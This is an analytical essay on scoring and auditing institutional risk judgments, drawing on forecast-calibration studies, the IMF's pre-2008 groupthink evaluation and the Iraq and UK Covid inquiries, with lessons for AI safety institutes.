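Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Four of the five events the institute gave an 80% chance happened, which is a perfect match. But two of the five it gave a 10% chance also happened, or 40%, so it underestimated the unlikely events.

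Statisticians can split the Brier score to show this:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty measures how hard the questions were. It is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that did not, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from those that did not. It is the squared gap between how often events happened in each group (40% and 80%) and how often they happened overall (60%), averaged across all ten judgments, which gives 0.04. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group. It is 0.045, all from the 10% group. The score is uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration, or 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.245.

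Ten judgments are too few to show that an institute judges risk badly. If the five unlikely events each had a 10% chance and were independent, two or more would still happen about 8% of the time. The institute would need to score perhaps a hundred judgments to draw firm conclusions about its calibration.

### What Canadian intelligence analysts achieved

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by an intelligence unit in the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. The analysts had given their judgments probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10. One wrote that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Experts on each subject then established what had happened.

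The mean Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who always gave the overall rate at which the events happened. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

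Mandel and Barnes found that moving each forecast further from 50% would have reduced the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But the adjustment also turned every 10% forecast into 0%. That might be acceptable for ordinary political questions, but an AI safety institute that did the same would erase its warnings about unlikely disasters, and its average score might well improve.

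Unclear wording also made many of the study's forecasts hard to score. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. The main analysis excluded these, along with the roughly 16% of forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes put each group back with rough values, the score worsened only to 0.090 and 0.097. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts but could convert only 2,013 into numbers. It again found good calibration and some underconfidence, and it found no sign that the analysts had done well merely because their topics were easy.

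AI forecasters should not expect to do as well. The Canadian forecasts mostly looked ahead a year or less, in a field where analysts had long experience. Technology may be harder to forecast. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 breakthroughs that *MIT Technology Review* had predicted 10 to 15 years earlier and found that four had reached $10 billion in sales. That threshold is demanding for a magazine's list, so the comparison with the Canadian forecasts is loose.

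Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy. Many instead hold critical reviews, in which experts discuss what went wrong. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* argues that experts who rely only on such reviews often draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

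### Why a record without disasters proves little

Scoring works when events happen reasonably often. Checking Anthropic's risk ratings by waiting could take centuries, and even a larger difference in risk takes a long time to detect. Suppose a company claims its systems have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and ten years pass without one. If the claim is right, the chance of a decade without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the true risk is 5% a year, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After those ten years, a reader who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should put only about 60% on the company's figure, up from 50%.

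Counting systems instead of years does not solve the problem. Thirty models in use for two years make sixty model-years, but if the models share a training method or safeguards, one flaw could affect them all, which makes them much closer to one trial than to sixty.

The Brier score favours complacent forecasts of rare disasters. In each year without a disaster, a forecaster who said 0% gets a perfect 0, one who said 1% gets 0.0001, and one who said 5% gets 0.0025. When a disaster does happen, the forecaster who said 0% scores 1 and the one who said 1% scores 0.98, so the warning improves the score by only 0.02. A logarithmic score, which takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the disaster occurs, but it still can't show which forecaster was right before then.

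### What can be scored instead

A 1% risk estimate usually rests on smaller claims that can be tested sooner. Suppose a company estimates a 50% chance that its model can supply a skill attackers lack, a 20% chance that a determined attacker would get past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that an attacker who got past them and gained the skill would carry out the attack. Multiplying these gives 1%. The company then hires testers, who get past the safeguards in 12 of 20 attempts. Replacing the 20% with this 60% triples the estimate to 3%, even though no harm has occurred. Hired testers may be better or worse than real attackers, and the three steps may not be independent, but an auditor now has specific claims to argue about.

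Stated reasons can be tested too. The Bank's staff use a method that the economists Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh developed to check whether the IMF had understood how budget cuts affect growth. In its basic form, it compares errors in one forecast with the level of another:

error in *y* = α + β × forecast of *x* + *u*

If β is above zero, *y* tends to exceed its forecast when the forecaster expects a high *x*, so the forecaster has probably underestimated how strongly *x* affects *y*. Kanngiesser and Willems used this test and found signs that the Bank had underestimated how much wage growth feeds into inflation two to three years later. The Bank calls such results indicative, because they change with the period chosen and can reflect a third factor. An AI safety institute might believe that models with higher scores on written biology tests give novices more help in the laboratory.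 Over a series of trials, it could check whether it had underestimated that help most for the highest-scoring models.

No such test is possible if the reasons for a judgment have been lost. Coroneo stresses that forecasters should record why they overrode a model, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether the override helped. The Bank's staff say they intend to record and evaluate these judgments more systematically. Hendry and Muellbauer want an error record to distinguish unforeseeable events, bad early data, model flaws and mistaken human adjustments. These categories would apply easily to AI. An institute's "no" could be wrong because an unexpected technique appeared, a test was faulty, its method tested too little, or a manager discounted a result.

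Reviewers can also score how an institution handled warning signs. Abiry and colleagues check whether recent errors are unusually large compared with past ones, and whether the bias has shifted in any of their moving windows. Because frequent checking produces more false alarms, they use a stricter threshold than they would for a single test. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended stating in advance what would invalidate a judgment. If an AI safety institute did this, its reviewer would need only the dates when the warning sign appeared, when staff noticed it, and when the institute changed its judgment or explained why it had not.

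## How did the IMF's evaluators find groupthink?

Scoring old forecasts shows how large an institution's errors were, but it rarely explains why capable people made them. A team at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, led by Ruben Lamdany and Nancy Wagner, tried to explain why the IMF had not warned its members before the crisis of 2007–09. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the team's report, concentrated on 2004 to 2007 and blamed several things, with groupthink prominent among them.

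### The yardstick

The IMF did not foresee the crisis, its timing or its size. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office regards crises and their triggers as inherently unpredictable, so it judged the IMF on whether it had noticed the weaknesses that left the financial system fragile, and on what it had told its members about them, rather than on its failure to predict the crisis. Under this standard, evaluators can fault an institution for missing a weakness even if no crisis follows.

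Some of the weaknesses were visible before the crisis. The FBI had warned of a mortgage fraud "epidemic" as early as 2004, and by mid-2006 American newspapers and magazines were covering the housing bubble on their front pages. But this standard still relies on hindsight, because only the crisis showed which weaknesses mattered. Economists in 2005 had other worries too, some of which came to nothing. The evaluators acknowledged this, saying that they were looking for lessons rather than holding people to account, and that hindsight helped with that.

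The evaluators also had to decide what counted as the IMF's view. Formally, it is only what the Executive Board endorses. They also counted the IMF's flagship publications, official statements by managers and senior staff, and notes for the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, because outsiders took these to be the IMF's view.

### Where the evidence came from

The team read published reports and internal papers, including departments' comments on one another's drafts and the minutes of Board meetings. It held interviews, focus groups and workshops with IMF staff and managers, Board members, national officials, private financial firms and other international bodies. It also used existing surveys of staff opinion. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Area Department Survey of Staff* summarises one that an IMF department ran among its own staff in October 2009. The department's countries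 were among those worst affected by the crisis.

The evaluators checked these sources against each other, a common technique called triangulation. They treated agreement between separate sources as confirmation, and looked harder at any view that stood alone, discarding it unless they found further support. That protects a report from gossip and grudges, but it suits an investigation of groupthink poorly, because a lone interviewee's unpopular explanation would have had trouble getting into the report. The interviewees were also not fully independent of one another, since all of them knew the outcome and most had probably read the same accounts of it.

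Ten people from outside the IMF, many of them central bankers during the period under review, met in Paris in October 2010 to discuss the preliminary findings. They broadly endorsed the analysis. The office published their comments as *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2010), a background paper with the same main title as the evaluation. One member, William White, was already part of the debate, having co-written a 2003 paper that the evaluators list among the early warnings.

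The dated documents are the most valuable part of this evidence, because nobody could revise them after the crash.

### What the IMF was telling its members

Twice a year the IMF publishes the *World Economic Outlook*, which covers growth and inflation, and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which covers banks and markets. In April 2007, a few months before the crisis began, the *Outlook* forecast that world growth would "continue to be strong" and judged that global economic risks had declined since September 2006.

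The stability report was more cautious. At various times it warned about complacent investors, inflated asset prices and complex financial products. But according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the warnings were general, did not estimate the possible damage, and were surrounded by reassurance. The IMF instead stressed the danger of a sudden fall in the dollar, caused by America's large trade and investment imbalances with other countries, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety.

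The IMF Board's confidential sessions were about as optimistic as the published reports, according to *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Banerji, 2010), a background paper on the IMF's global reports. The evaluators also found no evidence that senior policymakers heard anything different in private. This fairly convincingly rules out the possible defence that the IMF was being tactful in public and blunt in private.

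### Groupthink

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office took its definition of groupthink from the psychologist Irving Janis, who described it as the tendency of homogeneous, cohesive groups to consider issues only within a certain paradigm and not to challenge its basic premises. The evaluators described IMF staff as a cohesive group of macroeconomists. These economists believed that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble, and that crises were unlikely in rich countries with sophisticated markets.

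The belief about rich countries affected where the IMF looked for risks. In 2001, after a run of crises in emerging markets, it launched the Vulnerability Exercise, in which several departments together rated how vulnerable each emerging-market country was to a crisis. The exercise worked well for these countries. Using data up to September 2007, it gave a medium or high rating to every one that later asked for an IMF programme. In 2003–04 some senior staff and Board members suggested including rich countries, several of which had had serious financial crises, but the IMF left them out.

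The evaluators could not establish exactly why. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to inform the governments concerned that they were on the list. If that was the reason, the episode is poor evidence of groupthink, because an official who was reluctant to tell the US government may well have thought the United States belonged on the list.

The IMF extended the exercise to rich countries in 2009. Staff then ran the new version on data available in 2006, and it put Iceland, the United Kingdom and the United States in the high-risk group for the following year. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office cautioned that the designers had built this version with hindsight. They knew which countries had got into trouble and could choose their indicators accordingly, much as the designers of the Bank of England's 2025 model knew about the energy shock. A cleaner test would apply the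 emerging-market version, exactly as it stood in 2006, to the rich countries' figures for that year. This would show whether the IMF had missed warnings by leaving those countries out. Either test should also count the countries it flagged that came through unharmed.

Stronger evidence comes from the work the IMF considered good. In 2006 it set up a task force to improve the financial analysis in its country reports. In February 2007, the task force singled out the 2006 staff report on the United States as an example of best practice. Staff had relied in that report on indicators suggesting that systemic risks were "at a low ebb". The task force also used Iceland to illustrate proper analysis, and repeated the staff's finding that the country's financial system had been relatively robust. Iceland's banking sector grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%.

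The task force also praised the IMF's work on Germany, where staff had pressed the authorities by comparing German banks' profits with the higher profits elsewhere. A senior IMF official later told the evaluators that the profits of American and British banks were among the main warning signs the IMF had missed. These examples closely fit Janis's definition. The task force was meant to find weaknesses in the IMF's financial analysis, but it judged that analysis by the same beliefs that had produced the weaknesses. An AI safety institute could make the same mistake if it asked its own testers to pick its best past assessments before anyone had checked how those assessments turned out.

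### The chief economist's warning

The best-known evidence is the IMF's response to its own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan. In August 2005, at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he said that financial innovation could leave economies more exposed to turmoil, even though it helped to spread risk. He warned that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another, and that money managers had growing incentives to take risks. He urged his audience to prepare for a "low probability but highly costly downturn". The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument elsewhere, but it didn't change the IMF's work programme or its flagship reports.

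Interviewees disagreed about why the IMF did not heed Rajan's warning. According to the evaluation, the most common explanation was a belief that his scenario was improbable, mainly because most staff thought financial markets were inherently stable. According to Banerji, Rajan himself and the IMF's top managers considered such risks improbable and thought the global imbalances were more dangerous. Dismissing the warning because most staff took stable markets for granted would be groupthink, whereas in Banerji's account the IMF ranked its risks in the wrong order.

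Even then, a low probability was a weak reason to do nothing, because Rajan had argued that the downturn would be very costly. Other interviewees mentioned rivalry over who should lead on financial issues, or said that some of the IMF's financial experts disagreed with his analysis. The evaluators concluded that, whatever the reason, it had been unclear who was responsible for following up.

IMF reports also rarely mentioned outside analysts who saw trouble coming, although staff had heard some of them in person. In September 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an IMF seminar that a bursting housing bubble could lead to "broader systemic banking problems". Two years earlier, David Folkerts-Landau of Deutsche Bank had urged the IMF to find out who was holding credit risk, the risk that borrowers would not repay. Since staff almost certainly knew of such views, the evaluators attributed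 the missing references to an insular culture.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Early Analysis and Diagnosis of Factors Leading to the Crisis* lists more of these warnings, from economists such as Robert Shiller and Paul Krugman and the investor Michael Burry. The list shows that the IMF could have found and discussed the argument, but not that a sensible reader in 2006 should have believed it, because the evaluators compiled the list after the crash from people who had turned out to be right. Other analysts were no doubt issuing confident warnings about things that never happened.

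### Confirmation bias and intellectual capture

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office uses "confirmation bias" to mean the tendency to notice only information that fits one's expectations and ignore the rest. The evaluators thought it might explain why staff concentrated on imbalances and the dollar and largely ignored evidence of other risks.

In their clearest example, IMF staff had repeatedly advised the United States to cut its budget deficit in order to narrow its current account deficit, roughly the gap between what the country spends abroad and what it earns there. In 2006 the IMF's own policy department found that the current account had moved closely with households' saving and investment and showed little correlation with the government's budget. The IMF still gave little attention to policies that would have addressed household borrowing, which was feeding the housing boom.

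The evaluators wrote that IMF staff were sometimes "in awe of" the authorities in rich countries, who had better access to banking data and employed many highly qualified economists. They called this "perhaps" a case of intellectual capture, meaning that staff were overly influenced by the reputation and expertise of the people they were supposed to assess. The evaluators' outside advisers said the capture appeared to be "complete".

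A comparison of Ireland and the United Kingdom supports the idea. The same unit of the IMF's European Department covered both countries. It told Ireland that its banks were exposed to an overheated property market. Staff also worried that British property prices might fall, but they considered the effect on consumer spending, not on the banks. The IMF also repeatedly warned several smaller countries with similar weaknesses. Because the same unit handled both Ireland and the United Kingdom, lack of skill is a poor explanation for the difference. Deference to British officials is more plausible, though the comparison can't show whether staff admired them or were reluctant to annoy them. The difference was also one of degree, since the IMF still called the outlook for Ireland's financial system "positive" in a mid-2006 assessment.

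AI safety institutes are open to the same kind of influence. They depend on AI companies for early access to models and for much of what they know about the models' training, and many of the leading experts work at those companies.

### Dissent that changed nothing

Many people at the IMF did object. In spring 2005 a Board member said that the staff's favourable assessment "merely describes the calm before the storm". That autumn one department wrote in comments on a draft that the truly damaging bubbles are those that last until almost every institution believes in a "new paradigm".

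The largest dispute was over the stability report of spring 2006. The report argued that banks had made the financial system "more resilient" by passing credit risk on to other investors, despite listing nine caveats, beginning with a lack of detailed data. The IMF's top managers suggested calling the analysis tentative. Banerji writes that most Board members found the conclusions too optimistic, but she counts ten of 24, with 37% of the votes. Another five, with 18%, agreed with reservations. The official summary of the meeting recorded the doubts, yet the conclusion became accepted wisdom at the IMF.

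In June 2006 a team of the IMF's financial experts wrote an internal paper for talks with the largest economies. The team concluded that American and European banks would withstand the scenarios it had been given, but warned that its information was "crude and partial". It described how losses on new kinds of mortgage could spread through institutions whose exposure nobody knew, and asked for a dialogue with regulators to fill the gaps. A briefing document initially reflected the paper's main conclusions, but one staff member said the paper then "disappeared into hyperspace".

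People at several levels of the IMF questioned the shared belief in writing, yet the headline message stayed the same. This does not fit a pure case of groupthink, in which nobody questions the belief. Groupthink may describe the staff who wrote the reports, but it cannot explain why their colleagues' objections had so little effect. To explain that, the evaluators looked at how the IMF organised its work.

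### Why the objections had so little effect

Staff tended not to share information or seek advice outside their own units, which the IMF Independent Evaluation Office called working in silos. In one survey, almost half of the respondents from departments responsible for individual countries said they seldom or never used the stability report. Some departments even saw a risk when reading another department's draft but missed it in their own work. The research department urged that the stability report examine what falling house prices would do to American banks, but did not raise a similar alarm in its own *Outlook*. In August 2008 the IMF issued two reports on Iceland. Staff suggested in one that the banking system was resilient, and warned in the other that the economy could face "severe financial strain".

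Departments reviewed each other's drafts, but usually near the end, when the authors had made up their minds and it was often too late for significant changes. In one department's survey of its own staff, fewer than a third of respondents agreed that the department's views were heard in these reviews. Almost half saw incentives as a serious obstacle, for instance because staff got little credit for good comments. The survey took place after the crisis, so some respondents may have been explaining away their own silence. Still, the results match what the documents show about what happened to the comments people did make.

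Staff also saw that the IMF did not penalise assessments that conformed to the prevailing view, even when they proved wrong. Dissent was riskier, and many staff censored themselves. For example, if an economist privately put the chance of a crisis at 20%, a warning would have looked foolish four times in five. If the economist kept quiet and a crisis came, they would have been wrong along with everyone else, without being penalised. The economist therefore had a reason to conform even without sharing the group's beliefs.

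Turnover made follow-up harder. The IMF had three Managing Directors and an acting one in the run-up to the crisis, and in 2006 it merged the department that produced the stability report with another. The staff's favourite economic models were also a problem because they represented money and financial markets only crudely. The evaluators admitted that they used "subjective judgments" to decide how much each factor mattered. They did not count a lack of data or political pressure as core causes, except possibly for the self-censorship that political pressure encouraged.

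### How the staff replied

IMF staff responded to the evaluation in writing for the Board meeting of 26 January 2011. They accepted that the IMF had failed to call attention to the growing risks, and strongly agreed with the thrust of the recommendations. Their main disagreement was with the evaluators' explanation for the failure.

IMF staff called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". The complaint is reasonable, because saying that a group never challenged its premises adds little to saying that it was wrong, unless someone shows why the group kept those premises. Staff also argued that they had considered contrary views, weighed them against a much larger body of mainstream evidence, and judged incorrectly. The record partly supports them. They had heard the contrary views, and some of the IMF's financial experts had reasons for disagreeing with Rajan. But when senior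 staff explained what happened to the June 2006 paper, they cited departmental boundaries and the merger as well as more reassuring assessments from colleagues. If the IMF had weighed the paper and rejected it, they would have had less reason to mention the administrative obstacles.

Staff objected more strongly to the evaluators' treatment of data. They said that a lack of information about banks' hidden exposures, and about lightly regulated lenders outside the banking system, had "severely hampered" their analysis. That information might have shown them whether new financial products were spreading risk or concentrating it. The evaluators replied that the IMF had ignored or misread data it did have, such as the growth of credit. They also pointed out that in April 2008 the IMF estimated that losses could reach $1 trillion, even though it had gained no additional access to data, and that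 it had praised the American financial system despite the missing information.

The June 2006 paper gives each side some support. It lacked important data, as the staff said, but it also pointed out the gap and asked for help filling it, and nobody followed up. People who lack data can be excused for missing a danger, but not for being confident that there is none. According to the IMF's summary of the Board meeting, many members still agreed with the staff that the lack of data was a concern.

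The evaluators had recommended a more diverse staff. The staff agreed with the aim but said the evidence did not support the recommendation, since most financial experts of every background had missed the crisis too. They added that the people the evaluators praised for their foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. They also said the evaluators had quoted them selectively, and that their reports on the United States and the United Kingdom had mentioned many of the weaknesses and misjudged only how much they mattered. The evaluators had said much the same about the stability report. The staff also disputed a claim about India, which is easier to settle from documents. They denied that the IMF had pressed the country to open up faster to foreign capital, and cited an earlier report by the evaluation office in their support.

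### The recommendations

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office made five general recommendations, each with more specific suggestions. The table lists one suggestion per recommendation, with the staff's response.

| Recommendation | A specific suggestion | Staff response |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage candour and dissenting views | Create a unit that studies unlikely but severe risks and reports directly to top management | It might not be useful, because it would overlap with a new early warning exercise |
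| Strengthen incentives to "speak truth to power" | Have an outside consultant regularly ask staff whether they feel able to challenge the IMF's views | Agreed on regular self-assessments with input from outsiders |
| Connect financial analysis with the rest | Require the financial department's approval for reports on the largest economies | Poorly justified, and another approval could increase the pressure to conform |
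| Break down silos | Involve other departments earlier | Agreed, but said that a new review process already did this, and wanted more specific advice |
| Give members a clear, consistent message about risks | Be ready to err more often towards emphasising risks | Could produce routine lists of risks and more false alarms |

The IMF's Managing Director and Board both broadly endorsed the recommendations. The Managing Director called the failure to warn "a humbling fact" but said the recommendations were very general, and a number of Board members opposed the new risk unit.

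Several Board members shared the staff's worry that if the IMF warned about every country every year, governments would stop listening, and it would be no better placed before the next crisis than it was before the last. The evaluators thought that missing a crisis was the worse error and wanted the IMF to accept more false alarms. Neither they nor the staff said how many false alarms one timely warning would be worth. Without such a figure, a later evaluator would find it hard to say whether the IMF had begun to warn too often or still warned too rarely.

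## How can groupthink be told from an honest shared mistake?

Anyone can accuse a group of groupthink once its shared conclusion turns out to be wrong. The charge is hard to answer because a group that suppressed its doubts and one that weighed the evidence carefully can both agree and be wrong. IMF staff made a similar complaint about the evaluation of their work before the financial crisis. Agreement also can't explain failure if successful groups agree as much as failed ones. Groups do agree when they are right, often because the evidence is good, but few inquiries examine those cases.

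An evaluator therefore needs evidence that could show either groupthink or an honest mistake, preferably from records that people wrote before they knew the outcome. Inquiries into two failures give some idea of where to look. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that the country had active weapons programmes, and before Covid-19, the British government wrongly believed that it was ready for a pandemic.

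### The argument over Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In July 2004, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that these judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence ..." (quoted in Kerr 2004, *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*).

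The committee blamed groupthink. It said that analysts, intelligence collectors and their managers all presumed that Iraq had active and growing programmes, so they treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and ignored or played down contrary evidence. The agencies had formal procedures for challenging assumptions, but the presumption was so strong that nobody used them. The committee also described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying the uncertainties forward.

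Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, rejected the committee's diagnosis of groupthink in the work on Iraq. Robert Jervis was a political scientist who had studied an earlier intelligence failure for the CIA and later chaired its panel on declassifying historical documents, so he knew the agency well. He pointed out that groupthink, strictly speaking, happens in small, tightly knit groups whose members want one another's approval. But people in relative isolation did much of the work on Iraq, and many of the groups involved were large, with changing members. He accepted that the committee was using the word loosely, to mean a general pressure to conform, and that in this sense there was a good deal of truth in its diagnosis.

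Jervis's more important argument is that it was reasonable to conclude that Iraq probably had active weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein had pursued such weapons before and had used chemical ones. He had money, skilled technicians and strong incentives to rebuild his programmes, and he had no other apparent reason to obstruct inspectors. The real reasons were much stranger. Iraqi scientists, for example, would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. Jervis thinks that even analysts who made no errors should have reached the same conclusion, but they would have been less certain and would have explained how little direct evidence they had.

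The committee and Jervis both criticise the analysts for overconfidence and for leaving assumptions unexamined. They differ mainly over whether better work would have led to a different conclusion. An evaluator can therefore assess a conclusion separately from the confidence placed in it. If Jervis is right, the belief that Iraq had weapons programmes was an honest mistake, but the analysts' near certainty was unjustified even at the time.

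### Pandemic planning

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, identified three points on which British officials had reached a mistaken consensus. They thought the country was well prepared, assumed that preparing for pandemic influenza would be enough for any pandemic, and did not consider in advance how well measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as restrictions on contact, would work. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, attributed these mistakes at least partly to groupthink.

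She defines groupthink as people in a group tending to "think about the same things in the same way", which would cover almost any shared mistake. She acknowledges that the word only describes an outcome until somebody explains what caused it. Her own explanation is that either nobody had thought about these issues or nobody could get enough other people to think about them and act. The first would be an oversight, and only the second would mean that the system had resisted a challenge.

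Ten witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, put at least some of the blame on groupthink. Two rejected the idea: Jenny Harries, the chief executive of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, the Inquiry's expert witness on public health structures. The majority view is weak evidence of groupthink, because several of the ten had held senior posts during the years of planning, and groupthink is a fairly comfortable explanation for people in that position since it spreads the blame.

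The Inquiry's second report, from November 2025, covers decisions during the pandemic and includes a clearer example of an honest mistake. According to the BBC, the Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March 2020, but that scientific advisers did not recommend a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Better data might have corrected this mistake. But the Inquiry also found that Whitty did not want Britain to abandon containment before any other country had, and better data about Britain would not necessarily have changed his mind.

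Neither inquiry offers a procedure for telling groupthink from an honest shared mistake, but their evidence suggests five questions that an evaluator could try to answer from an institution's records.

### Did anyone disagree, and did they get an answer?

The many disagreements over parts of the Iraq estimate count against the idea that everybody simply went along with the group. The CIA believed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but experts at the Department of Energy did not. The State Department's intelligence bureau was the most sceptical about nuclear weapons, and Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq meant its drones to carry chemical or biological agents.

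The objections were not properly considered, though. An interagency group was supposed to rule on technical disputes such as the one about the tubes, but it never did. George Tenet, who led both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, apparently did not know about the dispute until analysts were writing the estimate. The Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and nobody asked what evidence it had for this if the tubes were for something else. Jervis says a weak answer would have been a reason to doubt the conclusion.

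In Britain, the government's own exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly exposed problems with testing, tracing, isolation, border controls and the capacity of hospitals and social care. Hallett found that officials produced lengthy plans and guidance but did not build what was missing. Her reasons include bureaucracy, high staff turnover and the diversion of people to prepare for a no-deal Brexit, none of which requires groupthink. An evaluator who finds an unanswered objection should therefore trace what happened to it. If someone rejected it because "everybody knows" otherwise, that suggests groupthink, but if it sat in a file after its author changed jobs, the problem is record-keeping.

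### Did anyone write down the key assumption and test it?

The Iraq analysts did worst on this question. They knew they were seeing less than a full weapons programme, and assumed that Iraq was hiding the rest. In one memo, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors for biological weapons production units "indicate they are well hidden". If even a failed search confirms the belief that weapons exist, no search can count against it.

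Analysts could have avoided this by listing what they should expect to see if the programmes existed. A revived nuclear programme would need other centrifuge parts besides tubes, and mobile laboratories making biological weapons would need safety measures. The analysts had no evidence of either. They did not reassess their conclusions even when UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no trace of the weapons.

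The agencies had a good reason to expect deception. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered they had greatly underestimated Iraq's programmes, partly because Iraq had hidden so much. Jervis also warns that nobody can re-examine every assumption, and that it is hard to know beforehand which ones matter. But the belief in Iraqi deception supported most of the other judgments, so it should have been among the first assumptions they re-examined.

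The British government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered just influenza. The government's expert committees had little chance to challenge this. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the committee on vaccination, told the Inquiry that, as far as he knew, the health department had never asked it to consider planning for other pandemics. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee for new respiratory viruses, said ministers and officials filled its agendas with tasks, which left no time for the unexpected. She said she had assumed other groups might be discussing the wider questions.

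An evaluator who read only these committees' minutes might find sensible answers to every question and no sign of suppressed dissent, so they would also need to read the requests the committees received. An AI safety institute could make the same mistake by asking outside experts whether its biology tests were sound without ever asking whether biology was the right thing to test.

### Did outsiders with the same data disagree?

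An honest mistake is more likely if people with no loyalty to the group saw the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. Apparently every intelligence service believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, including those of countries that opposed the war. Pressure from the White House or habits peculiar to the CIA could hardly explain that agreement, and Jervis considers it some of the best evidence in the analysts' favour.

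Agreement from other countries, however, has the same weakness as peer benchmarks for forecasts, because the peers may share a source of error. Much of the American case on biological weapons depended on an informant code-named Curveball, who invented his story. German intelligence handled him and passed on his reports. American analysts also received such vague descriptions of their sources that they overestimated how many people were reporting. The CIA's view of the aluminium tubes came largely from one analyst who had worked in the enrichment industry. An evaluator should therefore find out how many independent opinions lie behind an agreement before giving it weight.

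Some outsiders, such as the UN inspectors, did have better evidence because they could visit sites in person. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) presents part of a study that compared the agencies' assessments with the inspectors' findings. The agencies' failure to respond to those findings is a stronger sign of closed minds than their original agreement with the French or the Germans. The State Department's scepticism is harder to interpret. Its analysts doubted that Iraq was seriously trying to buy uranium from Niger, but according to Jervis this was because they thought Iraq would expect to be caught, not because they had read the reports more carefully. Their dissent shows that the evidence could be read differently, but it doesn't show that the majority was careless.

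Outsiders also admired Britain's pandemic planning. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the country second overall and first for its ability to respond rapidly to an epidemic. But Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the Inquiry that his agency had only ever planned for a few hundred cases of a dangerous infectious disease. People ranking many countries are unlikely to have examined that limit, so the ranking is weak evidence that an informed outsider would have made the same mistake.

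### Did anyone review the successes?

A review of failures alone cannot show that groupthink caused them. Jervis makes this criticism of the official reports on Iraq, and he suspects that analysts agree just as often when they turn out to be right. His own study is about two failures, but he partly makes up for this by comparing different judgments within the Iraq case.

The most useful comparison is with the agencies' judgment about terrorism. The Bush administration pressed them hard to find a working alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The agencies consistently and correctly replied that there was no credible evidence of one. They also warned that the aftermath of an invasion would be difficult. A general culture of conformity therefore can't fully explain why the same agencies were wrong about weapons at the same time. Jervis's explanation covers both results. Analysts relied heavily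 on plausibility in each case, and weapons fit their view of what Saddam wanted, while an alliance with al-Qaeda did not.

Reviewing successes is practical. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* mentions an agency course that ran from 1983 to 1992, the Seminar on Intelligence Successes and Failures, in which analysts presented informal case studies.

The Covid Inquiry was set up to examine a disaster, so it had less reason to do this. Hallett does describe one useful challenge, from an influenza exercise in 2016. Officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, supposedly to save more lives. He refused, and the officials developed new procedures for such decisions. To find out whether groupthink caused the failures, an evaluator would also have to look at emergencies for which Britain had planned well and see whether those planners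 had argued more.

### Did staff expect a penalty for disagreeing?

People who kept quiet out of fear may not admit it later. A Senate investigator told Richard Kerr, who had led one of the CIA's internal reviews, that the committee had heard of analysts feeling pressured but couldn't find any. Kerr replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you." In confidential interviews of his own, Jervis heard hints that managers had moved some people off Iraq, but nobody blamed their own errors on political pressure.

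He still believes analysts knew their superiors would criticize any suggestion that Iraq's capabilities were limited. Before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the UN in February 2003, a CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims. The officer's boss replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. But many of the mistaken beliefs date from before Iraq became a pressing political issue. Fear of a penalty therefore better explains why the agencies didn't reconsider in the last months before the war than why they reached their original conclusion. Evaluators will miss this difference if they treat the whole period as one.

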